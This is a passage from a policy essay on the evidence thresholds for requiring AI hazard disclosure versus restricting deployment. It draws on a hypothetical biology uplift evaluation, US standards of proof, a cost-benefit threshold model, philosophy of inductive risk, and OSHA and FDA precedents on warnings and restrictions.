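# How much evidence to require before mandating disclosure of AI hazards or restricting deployment

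## Standards of proof and the cost of acting wrongly

Governments have two broad ways of dealing with a product that may be dangerous. They can require its maker to gather and share information, by ordering a test, a published result or a warning. They can also limit the product itself, by licensing it, restricting who may use it or banning it. Legislators have done both with chemicals and medicines for decades, and are now doing both with artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments should often require less evidence for a warning than for a ban, because a warning usually costs less, but this reasoning fails in some important cases.

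Suppose that a developer recruits 100 people with no laboratory training and gives them written problems about growing a dangerous virus. Fifty use the developer's new model and 50 use a search engine. Of the people using the model, 31 pass, compared with 22 of those using the search engine. A test of what a model can do is called a capability evaluation. The gap between the groups measures uplift, which is how much the model raises people's success compared with the tools they would otherwise have. The result suggests, but does not prove, that the model helps novices do something dangerous. The sample is small, written problems are not laboratory work (though researchers have also run a biology trial in a laboratory), and anyone who wanted to grow the virus would also need materials and equipment. What may the government require of the developer on this evidence?

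One difficulty is that the test provides evidence about a hazard, while the government mostly cares about risk. A hazard is the capacity to cause harm under some conditions, and risk is how likely and how severe the harm is in actual use. A model that can coach a novice through virus culture is a hazard even on a locked server. The risk depends on who gets access, how many of them mean harm, and whether the developer's safeguards stop them. The test with 100 volunteers provides little evidence about any of these.

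### How the law grades evidence

Lawyers distinguish the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before a body may act or find a fact, from the burden of proof, which determines who must supply the evidence and so who loses when it is missing. A missing test therefore helps the developer if a model may be sold unless the government shows that it is dangerous, but hurts the developer if the model can't be sold until the developer shows that it is safe.

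The weakest standard in common use is a reason to suspect, meaning a specific fact that points towards danger and is enough to open an inquiry. The virus problems would surely meet it. The next standard, "substantial evidence", is less demanding than it sounds. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the US Supreme Court's majority described it as a term of art used when courts review an agency's factual findings. The agency needs "more than a mere scintilla" of evidence, and a reasonable mind must be able to accept that evidence as adequate. Michael Biestek had lost part of a disability claim because a job-market expert testified that the economy had 240,000 bench-assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs. She had relied partly on her own private surveys and declined to hand them over. The majority held that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony, and three justices dissented.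 By similar reasoning, an agency might base a finding about an AI model on an expert's account of tests whose raw data stay private, if the rest of the record gave a court grounds to trust the expert.

The substantial evidence standard is hard to rank with the other standards because it governs how a court reviews an agency's findings. A judge can think an agency probably got the facts wrong and still have to uphold its finding.

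"More likely than not", or preponderance of the evidence, means a probability above one half. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), an overtime pay case, the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that this is the default standard in American civil cases, reasoning that it lets the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally. "Clear and convincing evidence" is stricter. Courts require it where a statute or the Constitution does, and in a few cases where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as stripping someone of citizenship. "Beyond reasonable doubt", the criminal standard, is the strictest.

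None of the Supreme Court's examples of the stricter civil standard is a limit on selling a product. A developer that wants courts to demand more proof for a ban than for a warning will therefore probably need to rely on a statute or the Constitution rather than the general law of proof. The sales staff in the overtime case also argued that the employer, who already carried the burden of proof, should face the stricter standard because it controlled much of the evidence. The justices rejected this argument because employers also hold most of the evidence in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. AI developers likewise hold most of the evidence about their own models. A legislature that wants to correct for this can shift the burden of proof or order developers to test their models and publish the results, but courts are unlikely to correct for it by adjusting the standard.

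Justice Harlan, concurring in *In re Winship* (1970), a Supreme Court case about proof beyond reasonable doubt, explained why a legal system should have more than one standard of proof. If criminal courts convicted on a preponderance of the evidence, they would free fewer guilty people but convict far more innocent ones. He concluded that the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two mistakes. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, the default in civil cases.

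### Testing, reporting, warning and restricting

"Disclosure" can refer to several kinds of government order. A duty to test requires the developer to gather information. A duty to report requires it to hand over or publish what it found, or what it plans to do about it. A duty to warn requires it to tell users or the public that a hazard exists. A rule that bars release until the developer has filed its papers is a deployment restriction, though people sometimes call it a disclosure rule. A deployment restriction is a limit on releasing or using a model, such as a ban, a licence requirement, limited access or withdrawal.

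The evidence a government needs before mandating disclosure depends mainly on whether it is requiring a report or a warning. "With the model 31 of 50 people passed, and without it 22 of 50 did" is a report. It is true whether or not the model is dangerous, so a government can require it without taking a view on the danger and needs only a reason to think the numbers are worth having. "This model can help untrained people grow dangerous viruses" is a warning, and it is false if the model cannot do that, so a government needs evidence for the claim before making a developer publish it.

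### A simple cost model

Harlan's reasoning carries over from verdicts to safety measures. Let H be the harm that will follow if the hazard is real and nobody acts. A measure costs K, whether or not the hazard is real, and removes a share e of the harm if it is. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. The expected saving is then p × e × H, and the measure is worth taking when this exceeds K, which is to say when

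p > K / (eH).

The right-hand side is the measure's evidence threshold, the probability of a real hazard at which the measure becomes worthwhile. It comes from weighing the same two mistakes. Acting against a hazard that does not exist wastes K, and failing to act against a real one forgoes eH − K. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of both, which is K/(eH).

The rule is a special case of what the philosopher Richard Jeffrey called the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Under this criterion, one multiplies the value of each outcome by one's degree of belief in it, adds up the products for each possible act, and chooses the act with the largest total. His example is a skater who thinks it four times as likely as not that the ice on a lake will hold. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a dunking is bad, the total is 4 − 1 = 3 for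 trying the ice and 0 for staying off, so the skater should try it. If the dunking is five times as bad, the total for trying the ice is 4 − 5 = −1, so the skater should stay off, even though the evidence about the ice has not changed.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works for a label and a restriction. Suppose H is 1,000 units. The label costs 2 units and removes a tenth of the harm, because a few customers read it and take care. The restriction costs 200 units, mostly in benefits that honest users lose, and removes four fifths of the harm.

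| Measure | Cost K | Share of harm removed, e | Worth taking above p = (H = 1,000) | Worth taking above p = (H = 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Restriction | 200 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Label that hardly works | 2 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.004 |

With the first label and H at 1,000, the common-sense view holds. Below a probability of 0.02, the government should leave the model alone, and just above that it should order the label. The restriction becomes better than doing nothing at 0.25, but the label is still better than the restriction until 800p − 200 equals 100p − 2, at a probability of about 0.28.

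The last row shows that a warning can need more evidence than a restriction. A label can fail because nobody reads it, because people have seen so many warnings that they ignore them, or because the only readers who matter want to do harm. The bad label costs as little as the good one, but requiring it is justified only if p is above 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the restriction. If p is between those values, the government would be justified in restricting the model but not in requiring the label. This ordering depends on K/e, the cost per unit of effectiveness, which is 20 for the good label, 250 for the restriction and 400 for the bad label. H doesn't affect the ordering because it divides both thresholds equally. Disclosure therefore needs less evidence than restriction only when its K/e is lower, and somebody has to check that for each kind of disclosure.

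Both thresholds depend on H, the size of the harm. If the harm is 100 times larger, the restriction is justified at a probability of 0.0025, or one in 400. The threshold for requiring a label is still lower, but the difference hardly matters in practice, because an ambiguous test like the one with the 100 volunteers could easily raise p above both. People may therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to restrict a model, solely because they disagree about how bad the worst case would be.

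The restriction's threshold of 0.25 also does not match the legal standards. At a probability of 0.3, the hazard is probably not real, but the restriction is still the best choice on these numbers. A statute that let an agency restrict a model only after finding it more likely than not to be dangerous would prevent this restriction. Legislators can avoid the problem by changing what the agency has to prove. An agency can show that "there is a substantial chance that this model gives novices real help" is more likely than not to be true, even when it cannot show the same for "this model gives novices real help".

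The model treats K as a single sum, although a needless restriction mostly burdens the developer and its customers, while strangers bear most of H. It also leaves out how easily a government can undo a measure, and it assumes that someone can put a number on p.

### When nobody knows the probability

That last assumption is the most doubtful for a new AI model. Jeffrey acknowledged that the leading statisticians of his day thought many hypotheses had no justifiable probability. One of them, Abraham Wald, proposed the minimax rule for such cases. It doesn't use p, and it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With H at 1,000, the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 for doing nothing, 902 for the good label (the label's cost plus the harm that remains), and 400 for the restriction. Minimax therefore picks the restriction, and would do so even if everyone thought the hazard wildly unlikely.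 Jeffrey called the rule an unprofitable extreme of caution as a general policy. It amounts to acting as though nature were an opponent out to hurt the chooser. He allowed that maximum caution may sometimes be wise, but said that an account of when was missing. Anyone who argues for restricting a model because its dangers are unknown needs to provide that account.

A government that does not know p can often do better by paying, or making the developer pay, to find out. Suppose the best guess for p is 0.1. On the numbers above, the label is then the right choice, with an expected net gain of 8 units (0.1 × 100 − 2). Suppose also that a test detects a real hazard nine times out of ten and raises a false alarm one time in ten. It will come out positive 18 per cent of the time. After a positive result, p rises to 0.5 and the restriction has an expected net gain of 200 units. After a negative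 result, p falls to about 0.012, too low to justify even the label. The expected gain with the test is therefore 0.18 × 200 = 36 units, against 8 without it. The test removes no harm by itself, but it is worth up to 28 units, fourteen times the cost of the label, because it leads to better decisions.

A test is therefore worth nothing if no result could change what anyone does. If p is 0.9, a negative result from this test would lower it only to 0.5, and the government should still restrict the model. If p is 0.001, a positive result would raise it only to about 0.009, still too low to require the label. So even a duty to test has an evidence threshold, though a very low one. For this test it is near 0.002, before counting what the test costs. Jeffrey found the same pattern in Plato. Meno objects that nobody can inquire into what they do not already know, and Socrates replies that people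 will be better for trying. Jeffrey read the reply as a bet and, for amusement, valued the knowledge at 1,000, which makes inquiry rational even if its chance of success is as low as 0.001.

A test result that a developer keeps private can improve only that developer's decisions. Publishing it lets regulators, customers and rival laboratories act on it too, which is the main argument for requiring developers to report results as well as run tests.

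### Who decides what is enough

In the philosophy of science, Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies one, so they must decide when it is strong enough. People rightly want a high degree of confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic detonation would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in that form.

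In the drug example, the claim that the drug is not lethal needs strong evidence. Under Rudner's principle, a company would need rather little evidence that the drug is lethal before holding back the batch. The same applies to the virus problems. When the stakes are high, it takes more evidence to conclude that a model gives novices no real help, and less to act on the claim that it may give them some. The rule that serious matters need serious evidence is therefore no help until one knows which claim must be proved, and the burden of proof usually settles that.

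Rudner also applied the point to statistics. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time, and he quoted a textbook saying that there is nothing sacred about this figure. An ordinary two-sided test on the 31 and 22 passes gives about 7 per cent, so by the usual convention the developer could report no significant uplift. Someone more concerned about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm would have set the threshold at 10 per cent and reported a significant uplift.

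Jeffrey accepted the reasoning but rejected the premise that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should assign probabilities and let others decide. For example, a doctor about to inoculate a child needs to be surer that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey does. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Adopting the strictest user's standard does not help, because it is too strict for everyone else. If the scientist publishes a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against the consequences of being wrong in their own case.

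This is similar to the difference between a report and a warning. A report lets a hospital, an insurer and a health ministry each set its own threshold for acting, whereas a compulsory warning, or a finding that a model "passed", sets one threshold for all of them. Whoever wrote the wording has already weighed the possible mistakes on their behalf.

Rudner anticipated this objection. He argued that to state that the probability is 0.3 is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.3, so stating a probability also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he listed Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and granted that these difficulties might be fatal to it. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's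 argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She argues that they must make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

The more damaging reply to Jeffrey comes from laboratory practice. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) used the philosopher Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She argued that scientists run this risk long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify what they see and interpret it. These choices shape the probability given to decision-makers, who may never learn about them.

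Her case is dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats, with about 50 females at each dose, and regulators relied heavily on it. Pathologists then examined the same slides of female rat liver at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the third reading, in 1990. Its seven experts could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities and decided by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will produce few false alarms but miss some cancers, which leads to rules that are too weak, while calling every borderline growth malignant pushes regulators towards rules that are too strict. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally limit such leanings, but at the two higher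 doses, where most of the borderline cases were, the livers showed visible signs of poisoning that revealed the dose.

The study was also too small to detect low risks. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a group of 50 could not reveal it, yet the same rate would mean a great many cases in a population of millions. Some scientists took the lack of a visible effect at that dose as a sign that dioxin is harmless below a certain level, while others attributed it to the small sample. Countries that accepted the idea of a harmless level set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries, such as the United States, that did not. Larger studies would help, but one with 200 rats already cost roughly $3 million.

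Whoever marks the virus problems is in the same position as the pathologists. Some answers will be half right, and consistently passing or failing them could move the 31 and the 22 by several people in either direction. Douglas seems to be right that every number depends on such choices, which weakens the claim that a report asserts nothing about danger. But reports are still not equivalent to warnings. The 1980 and 1990 pathologists could challenge the original count because the slides still existed and they could examine them. If a developer publishes only its pass rates, outsiders have to accept its marking too. If it also has to keep the answers and marking rules and let others see them, someone who weighs the two mistakes differently can re-mark the borderline cases.

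## Workplace chemicals: hazard labels and exposure limits

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, controls dangerous chemicals mainly by requiring manufacturers to describe a chemical's hazards on labels and data sheets and by limiting how much of it workers may breathe in. Both kinds of rule rest on the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 and often apply to the same substance. But from 1983 to 2012, a single sound study was enough to require a warning, whereas OSHA could tighten an exposure limit only by showing that the old limit left workers at significant risk.

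### One study is enough for a warning

Congress wanted workers to know about all the hazards they face, but OSHA took thirteen years to produce a general rule. Under OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1983), usually called the Hazard Communication Standard, a company that makes or imports a chemical has to assess its hazards. If the chemical is hazardous, the company must label the containers and send its customers a safety data sheet, which describes the health effects in more detail. The customers must then train their own workers to use the labels and sheets. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1994), a later revision, makes clear that the manufacturer's assessment is a review of existing scientific evidence, so the standard requires companies to report hazards and warn people about them, but not to do their own testing.

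Under the 1983 definition, a chemical was a health hazard if there was "statistically significant evidence based on at least one study" that it may harm the health of exposed workers. The study had to follow established scientific principles. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent tribunal that hears employers' appeals against OSHA citations, called the definition "very broad".

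Under Appendix B of the standard, in the version in OSHA's *HazCom 1994* (1994), if a study followed established scientific principles and reported statistically significant conclusions about a chemical's health effects, its results "shall be a sufficient basis for a hazard determination", and the manufacturer had to report them on the data sheet. Manufacturers had to use animal studies to predict effects on workers, because most chemicals lack good human data. If the National Toxicology Program or the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed a chemical as a carcinogen or potential carcinogen, manufacturers had to treat it as one. Experiments on cells in a dish were generally not enough on their own to establish a hazard.

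This standard was easy to meet, but it still excluded some evidence, such as statistically insignificant results like those on the virus problems. It also set no minimum effect size, and it applied whether or not workers would ever encounter a harmful dose.

### Benzene and significant risk

OSHA's attempt to tighten its limit on benzene shows how much more evidence it needs to restrict a chemical. Benzene is a fast-evaporating liquid found in motor fuel and used to make solvents, detergents and pesticides. In 1971 OSHA adopted an existing industry limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) in the air, averaged over an eight-hour day. By 1976 its research arm, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), considered benzene proven to cause leukaemia. A year later NIOSH reported at least five times the expected number of leukaemia cases among people who had worked at two Ohio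 plants in the 1940s. It also reported, wrongly, that exposures there had generally been no higher than 15 ppm.

In 1978 OSHA cut the limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm without claiming to have shown that 10 ppm was dangerous. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it proposed the new limit, it asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, but not on whether 10 ppm posed a significant risk.

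On OSHA's figures, as the Supreme Court recounted them, the lower benzene limit would have required employers to invest about $266 million in equipment and spend around $200 million more in the first year. It would have reduced exposure for about 35,000 workers. The initial cost per worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing to about $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene, where only 300 workers would have benefited. Stevens described the evidence of harm at 10 ppm as "sketchy at best".

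In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, concluded that OSHA may issue a health standard only after finding that workers face a significant risk and that a change in practices can reduce it. He reasoned that because thousands of workplace substances are known or suspected carcinogens, OSHA could impose enormous costs for little or no benefit if a small possibility of cancer were enough to justify a standard.

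OSHA argued that industry bore the burden of proof on risk, because the science was uncertain and any other rule would force the agency to wait for people to die. Stevens replied that whoever proposes a rule normally has to justify it. Congress had shifted the burden to industry in some laws about toxic substances, but not in this one. OSHA therefore had to show, on substantial evidence, that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presents a significant risk. Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion. Justice Powell did not, but he agreed that OSHA had failed to carry its burden, though he called the case close.

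OSHA has to show that a significant risk is more likely than not to exist, which is less demanding than showing that any particular worker will probably fall ill. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour. He also said that OSHA need not come close to scientific certainty. It may make cautious assumptions when it interprets data on carcinogens, provided that a body of reputable scientific thought supports those assumptions.

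OSHA might have won on these terms. An industry witness had estimated that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to roughly one death per 2,000 workers, which is much closer to the risk from the petrol vapour than to the risk from the chlorinated water. OSHA rejected the estimate as too low but did not replace it, relying instead on its view that no level of exposure was safe. OSHA lost because it had not made the necessary finding, and Stevens stressed that the justices were expressing no opinion on what findings the evidence could have supported.

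Powell would have allowed OSHA to rely on expert opinion if nobody could measure the risk, but he also thought that the cost of a limit must bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits. The plurality left the question of costs open. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court held that the Act does not require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits. The law on exposure limits differs from the cost model because OSHA must show that the risk is significant and that industry can afford the limit, but not that the expected savings exceed the cost.

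The benzene rule also banned skin contact with liquids containing more than a small proportion of benzene. Studies disagreed about whether benzene passes through the skin, and the only expert who testified about this said that a simple test could settle it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case first, held that OSHA had to obtain that information before making an established industry change how it worked. The Supreme Court did not rule on that requirement and struck down the ban because OSHA had not found a significant risk from skin contact. The appeals court's approach is attractive when a test is cheap and quick, but if a test takes years, workers bear the risk while the agency waits.

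### Monitoring as a backstop

The justices who required proof of significant risk for an exposure limit asked for less evidence when OSHA was only collecting information. Stevens recognised that any limit might be wrong. He wrote that if OSHA set the benzene limit at 5 ppm, it could still require employers to monitor the air and provide medical tests for workers exposed to less than that. The results would let OSHA keep checking its assumptions and could provide evidence for a lower limit. They would also allow employers to move unusually sensitive workers away from benzene before it did permanent damage.

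The decision did not depend on this passage, so the passage did not bind lower courts. But seven years later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government agencies, relied on it in *National Cottonseed Products Association v. Brock* (1987). Cotton dust can cause byssinosis, a disabling lung disease. OSHA had planned to halve the dust limit in cottonseed mills, but newer studies found no excess of the disease among American cottonseed workers. OSHA therefore dropped the limit for these mills but kept requiring medical examinations when a worker started and every two years after that, or every six months for workers with symptoms. The industry objected that OSHA could not require anything because it had itself found no significant risk.

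Judges Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Williams held that the significant-risk analysis for monitoring should be "considerably laxer" than for other workplace standards, and that a real possibility of significant risk was enough. They found that possibility in evidence from abroad, where dust levels were much higher. In one study of Egyptian mills, 35 of the 110 workers examined had symptoms of byssinosis. American workers also had some loss of lung function, and nobody knew exactly how the dust caused disease. The examinations would protect sensitive workers and let OSHA check whether it had been wrong to drop the limit. OSHA estimated that they would cost the whole industry $70,671 a year, less than 0.01 per cent of its revenue. The estimate left out some follow-up examinations, but the judges thought the error too small to matter.

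OSHA had been willing to find no significant risk partly because the examinations would reveal the disease if the agency was wrong. The duty to gather information therefore made it easier to do without a restriction. This works for a disease that doctors can detect early and that improves, or at least stops getting worse, when the worker leaves the dust. It would work much less well if the first sign of harm were a death.

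### Why warnings do not need proof chemical by chemical

The Hazard Communication Standard was harder to defend in this way because labels only convey existing knowledge, while medical examinations produce new information about a possible risk. The standard also covered hundreds of thousands of products, and OSHA had not shown that each one posed a significant risk.

In the Third Circuit's *Associated Builders and Contractors, Inc. v. William E. Brock* (1988), employers in construction and grain storage challenged OSHA's extension of the standard beyond manufacturing, arguing that the agency had to find a significant risk in each industry. The judges accepted that the benzene test applied, but held that a general finding could satisfy it. They reasoned that the standard was a disclosure rule covering thousands of substances in numerous industries, and that OSHA could not carry out its duty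 to protect all employees if it had to assess the risk and the need for disclosure for every substance in every industry. The builders also argued that their workers were already trained to handle hazardous materials. The judges answered that this training was, if anything, evidence of risk, and that written information could only improve it.

OSHA had made a general finding that people who work with hazardous chemicals without adequate information about them are at significant risk of harm. Employers who do not know what a solvent does cannot choose the right gloves or respirators, and workers who do not know may mistake poisoning for an ordinary illness. A label can reduce this risk even if the amount of chemical in the air stays the same.

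The evidence for this finding was fairly weak. OSHA acknowledged in 1983 that this rule, unlike many of its others, drew mainly on the experience and policy recommendations of participants in its hearings. Its main survey suggested that about 25 million Americans might encounter hazardous chemicals at work, but the data were ten years old. OSHA had also counted more than 174,000 illnesses reported over two years that chemicals had probably caused, but it had not established how many of them labels would have prevented. But few people disputed the need for a rule. Even the Chemical Manufacturers Association told OSHA that well-designed programmes for informing workers were beneficial and cost-effective.

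A general finding can be right on average and still require some useless warnings. The D.C. Circuit's *General Carbon Company v. Occupational Safety & Health Review Commission* (1988) is probably an example. The company made electrical brushes, mostly from copper and graphite, and shipped them to a plant in Rochester, New York, where two workers fitted them into windscreen-wiper motors. In the company's measurements, dust from the brushes reached at most 1.6 per cent of OSHA's exposure limit for copper and 6.8 per cent of the limit for graphite. OSHA did not dispute that levels were low, but it cited the company, without a fine, for shipping the brushes without a label. OSHA's proposed label, drafted by a hygienist who had never been to the Rochester plant, warned that long-term exposure may damage the lungs, kidneys and liver.

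The judges upheld the citation. OSHA had considered this objection in 1983, when several commenters asked it to require warnings only where workers faced a significant risk in normal use. It refused, reasoning that the risk varies with exposure but the hazard does not. Manufacturers usually cannot tell how their customers will use a chemical, so they describe all its hazards, and each employer explains to its own workers how much danger they face. This reasoning supports a general rule but is a poor reason to label these brushes, since everyone knew where the brushes were going. The judges noted that OSHA could have allowed a waiver for a company that proved its product harmless where customers used it. They found it reasonable not to offer one, because the agency might then have faced a burdensome investigation of each customer's workplace.

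Two years later, the same court applied this reasoning to data sheets in *Durez Division of Occidental Chemical Corp v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (D.C. Circuit, 1990). Durez sold a compound for making heat-resistant products such as pan handles, and the compound released small amounts of phenol when customers moulded it. The company's data sheet mentioned irritation of the eyes, skin and airways, but not that too much phenol can damage the liver, kidneys and heart. Durez said that no customer's workers would breathe in enough phenol to cause such damage. The judges held that Durez had to disclose the risk anyway, because the customer was better placed than the manufacturer to adjust the warning to its own workplace.

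Durez also complained that the rule would bury important warnings among unnecessary ones. The judges called this "overly dramatic", since the data sheet was four sparsely filled pages and a few more entries would not hide anything. They were probably right about that document, but their answer is less convincing in the case of a worker who handles fifty products, each with a sheet listing every harm its ingredients could cause at any dose.

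Neither company got a ruling on its best legal argument. The Act calls for warnings about hazards to which employees "are exposed", which may not include liver damage at doses they will never receive. General Carbon did not challenge the standard itself. Durez did, but the judges declined to consider the point because Durez had barely mentioned it to the review commission. The two decisions therefore establish that OSHA read its own standard reasonably, but not that the Act allows OSHA to require a warning regardless of the likely exposure.

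### The price of the higher bar

In 1989 OSHA tried to update its exposure limits with a single rule covering 428 substances. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, vacated the whole rule in 1992. According to the summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1992), the court found that OSHA had not adequately explained or supported its finding that the existing limits left workers at significant risk. The judges did not object to covering many substances in one rule, and they accepted that the illnesses were serious enough to regulate. OSHA needed to make the case for each of the 428 substances it wanted to limit, although a general finding had been enough to require warnings about thousands of chemicals.

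OSHA said in 2014 that it had exposure limits for fewer than 500 chemicals and had not updated 95 per cent of them since adopting them in 1971. Many were already old by then, because OSHA had taken them from industry bodies and earlier federal rules. A worker's data sheet may therefore list a danger discovered in the 1990s, while the legal limit still allows an amount of the chemical that experts considered acceptable in the 1960s.

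The significant-risk test only partly explains this. OSHA must also show that industry can meet each new limit, and the Eleventh Circuit found fault with its work on that too. OSHA can pass the significant-risk test. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson*, on ethylene oxide, judges accepted that several studies could together prove a significant risk even if each had scientific flaws. OSHA also estimated the leukaemia risk from benzene, as the plurality had told it to, and in 1987 it set the limit at 1 ppm, the same figure as in 1978. The extra evidence made the rule easier to defend in court, but for nine years employers could legally expose workers to ten times as much benzene.

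### From one study to the weight of evidence

The lower standard of evidence also has a drawback, because a single positive study may be a false alarm. If researchers run 20 independent tests on a harmless chemical, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. The one-study rule would then require a warning even if the other 19 tests found nothing.

The rule can go wrong with far fewer studies than that. Suppose one in five tested chemicals is harmful, and a study detects a harmful chemical 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm about a harmless one 5 per cent of the time. After one positive study, the probability that the chemical is harmful is 0.8. If two more studies of the same quality then find nothing, the probability drops to 0.15, below the initial 0.2. The rule would still require the manufacturer to warn of the hazard. A cheap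 and effective label may be worth having at 0.15, even though the hazard it describes is probably not real.

Under Appendix B, manufacturers had to examine all the relevant data, and OSHA allowed them to report other valid studies that tended to refute the finding of hazard. A data sheet could describe one study that found liver damage and two that did not, so that readers could weigh them. But the contrary studies could not remove the warning, and the label, which is the part most workers see, has little room to explain conflicting evidence.

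In 2012 OSHA changed the test when it rewrote the standard to follow the Globally Harmonized System, a United Nations scheme for classifying and labelling chemicals. For many health hazards, manufacturers now have to consider all the evidence together, including negative results. They also have to count valid experiments on cells, which had rarely been enough before, so the change can lead to more warnings as well as fewer. A single positive study "may justify classification" as a hazard if the researchers followed good scientific principles and the results are both statistically and biologically significant. OSHA revised the standard in 2024 to align it with a later edition of the UN scheme, but kept the requirement to weigh all the evidence and the sentence about single studies.

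The difference between "shall be a sufficient basis" and "may justify" matters most when the studies conflict. Under the old rule, a company that knew of one sound study showing a hazard had to disclose it, even if the company found the study unconvincing. The new rule lets the company weigh that study against the others. This is a better way to reach the truth if the weighing is impartial, but the manufacturer makes the first judgment and would usually prefer a label with fewer warnings. It faces the same kind of choice as the pathologists who re-read the dioxin slides, and if it makes a borderline decision not to classify, anyone who would have decided differently may never learn of it.

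## Medicines: boxed warnings, restricted use and withdrawal

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from the opposite position to OSHA, because a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Once a drug is on the market, the FDA can require warnings, restrict who may receive the drug or withdraw its approval. These measures differ in how much evidence they need and in what the FDA has to weigh.

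### What the FDA needs at each step

Under section 355 of title 21 of the US Code, nobody may sell a new drug without an approved application. The application must include full reports of the company's investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, as developers would under proposals to license AI models. It must prove effectiveness with "substantial evidence", which in drug law means adequate and well-controlled studies, far more than the "mere scintilla" in the disability case.

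A warning requires much less evidence. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on drug labels calls for a warning about a clinically significant adverse reaction when there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug, even if nobody has established that the drug causes it. The most serious warnings go in a box at the top of the label. The FDA decides which warnings need a box and ordinarily wants clinical data before requiring one.

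Companies normally need the FDA's approval before changing a label, but 21 CFR 314.70 lets them add or strengthen a warning without waiting for it. A company with new information that meets the reasonable-evidence standard can change the label as soon as the FDA receives its application, and the FDA decides afterwards whether the change may stay. A company cannot weaken a warning this way. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court relied partly on this rule when it held that patients may sue over an inadequate warning even if the FDA approved the label. A company can therefore be liable for waiting, which gives it a reason to warn early and perhaps too often.

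According to AAFP's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, written for family doctors, a label is enough to keep the benefits of most drugs above the risks. For a few drugs the FDA requires a REMS, which may limit who can prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. Under the statute, published on GovInfo, the FDA must first determine that a REMS is necessary to ensure that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the company must then submit a plan. Any restriction on distribution must address a specific serious risk that already appears on the label and be in proportion to that risk, so a drug restricted in this way also carries a warning.

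The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if clinical experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe. Under the regulation in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, it also has an easier route: it can withdraw approval if new evidence, together with the old, reveals that the drug is "not shown to be safe". The FDA must produce the new evidence and show that the company's original proof no longer holds up, but it does not have to prove that the drug does harm. Section 505(e) of the federal drug law, in SSA's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the Social Security Administration's copy of the Act as amended, also allows withdrawal if substantial evidence of effectiveness is lacking. If there is an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health can suspend approval immediately, and the company gets an expedited hearing afterwards.

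The test for a warning concerns only whether the drug may cause the reaction, but the tests for restriction and withdrawal also depend on the drug's benefits. Stronger measures therefore don't simply require a higher probability of harm. A cancer drug known to kill a few patients can stay on the market if it saves many more, while the FDA could withdraw a drug whose side effect is only suspected if the drug turns out not to work.

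### Rosiglitazone

In 1999, the FDA approved rosiglitazone (Avandia), which lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Several early trials recorded more heart problems among patients taking it than among those on placebo. In 2000, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*, the European regulator asked for a long-term study of heart disease and deaths. That study, the RECORD trial, did not report its final results until 2009.

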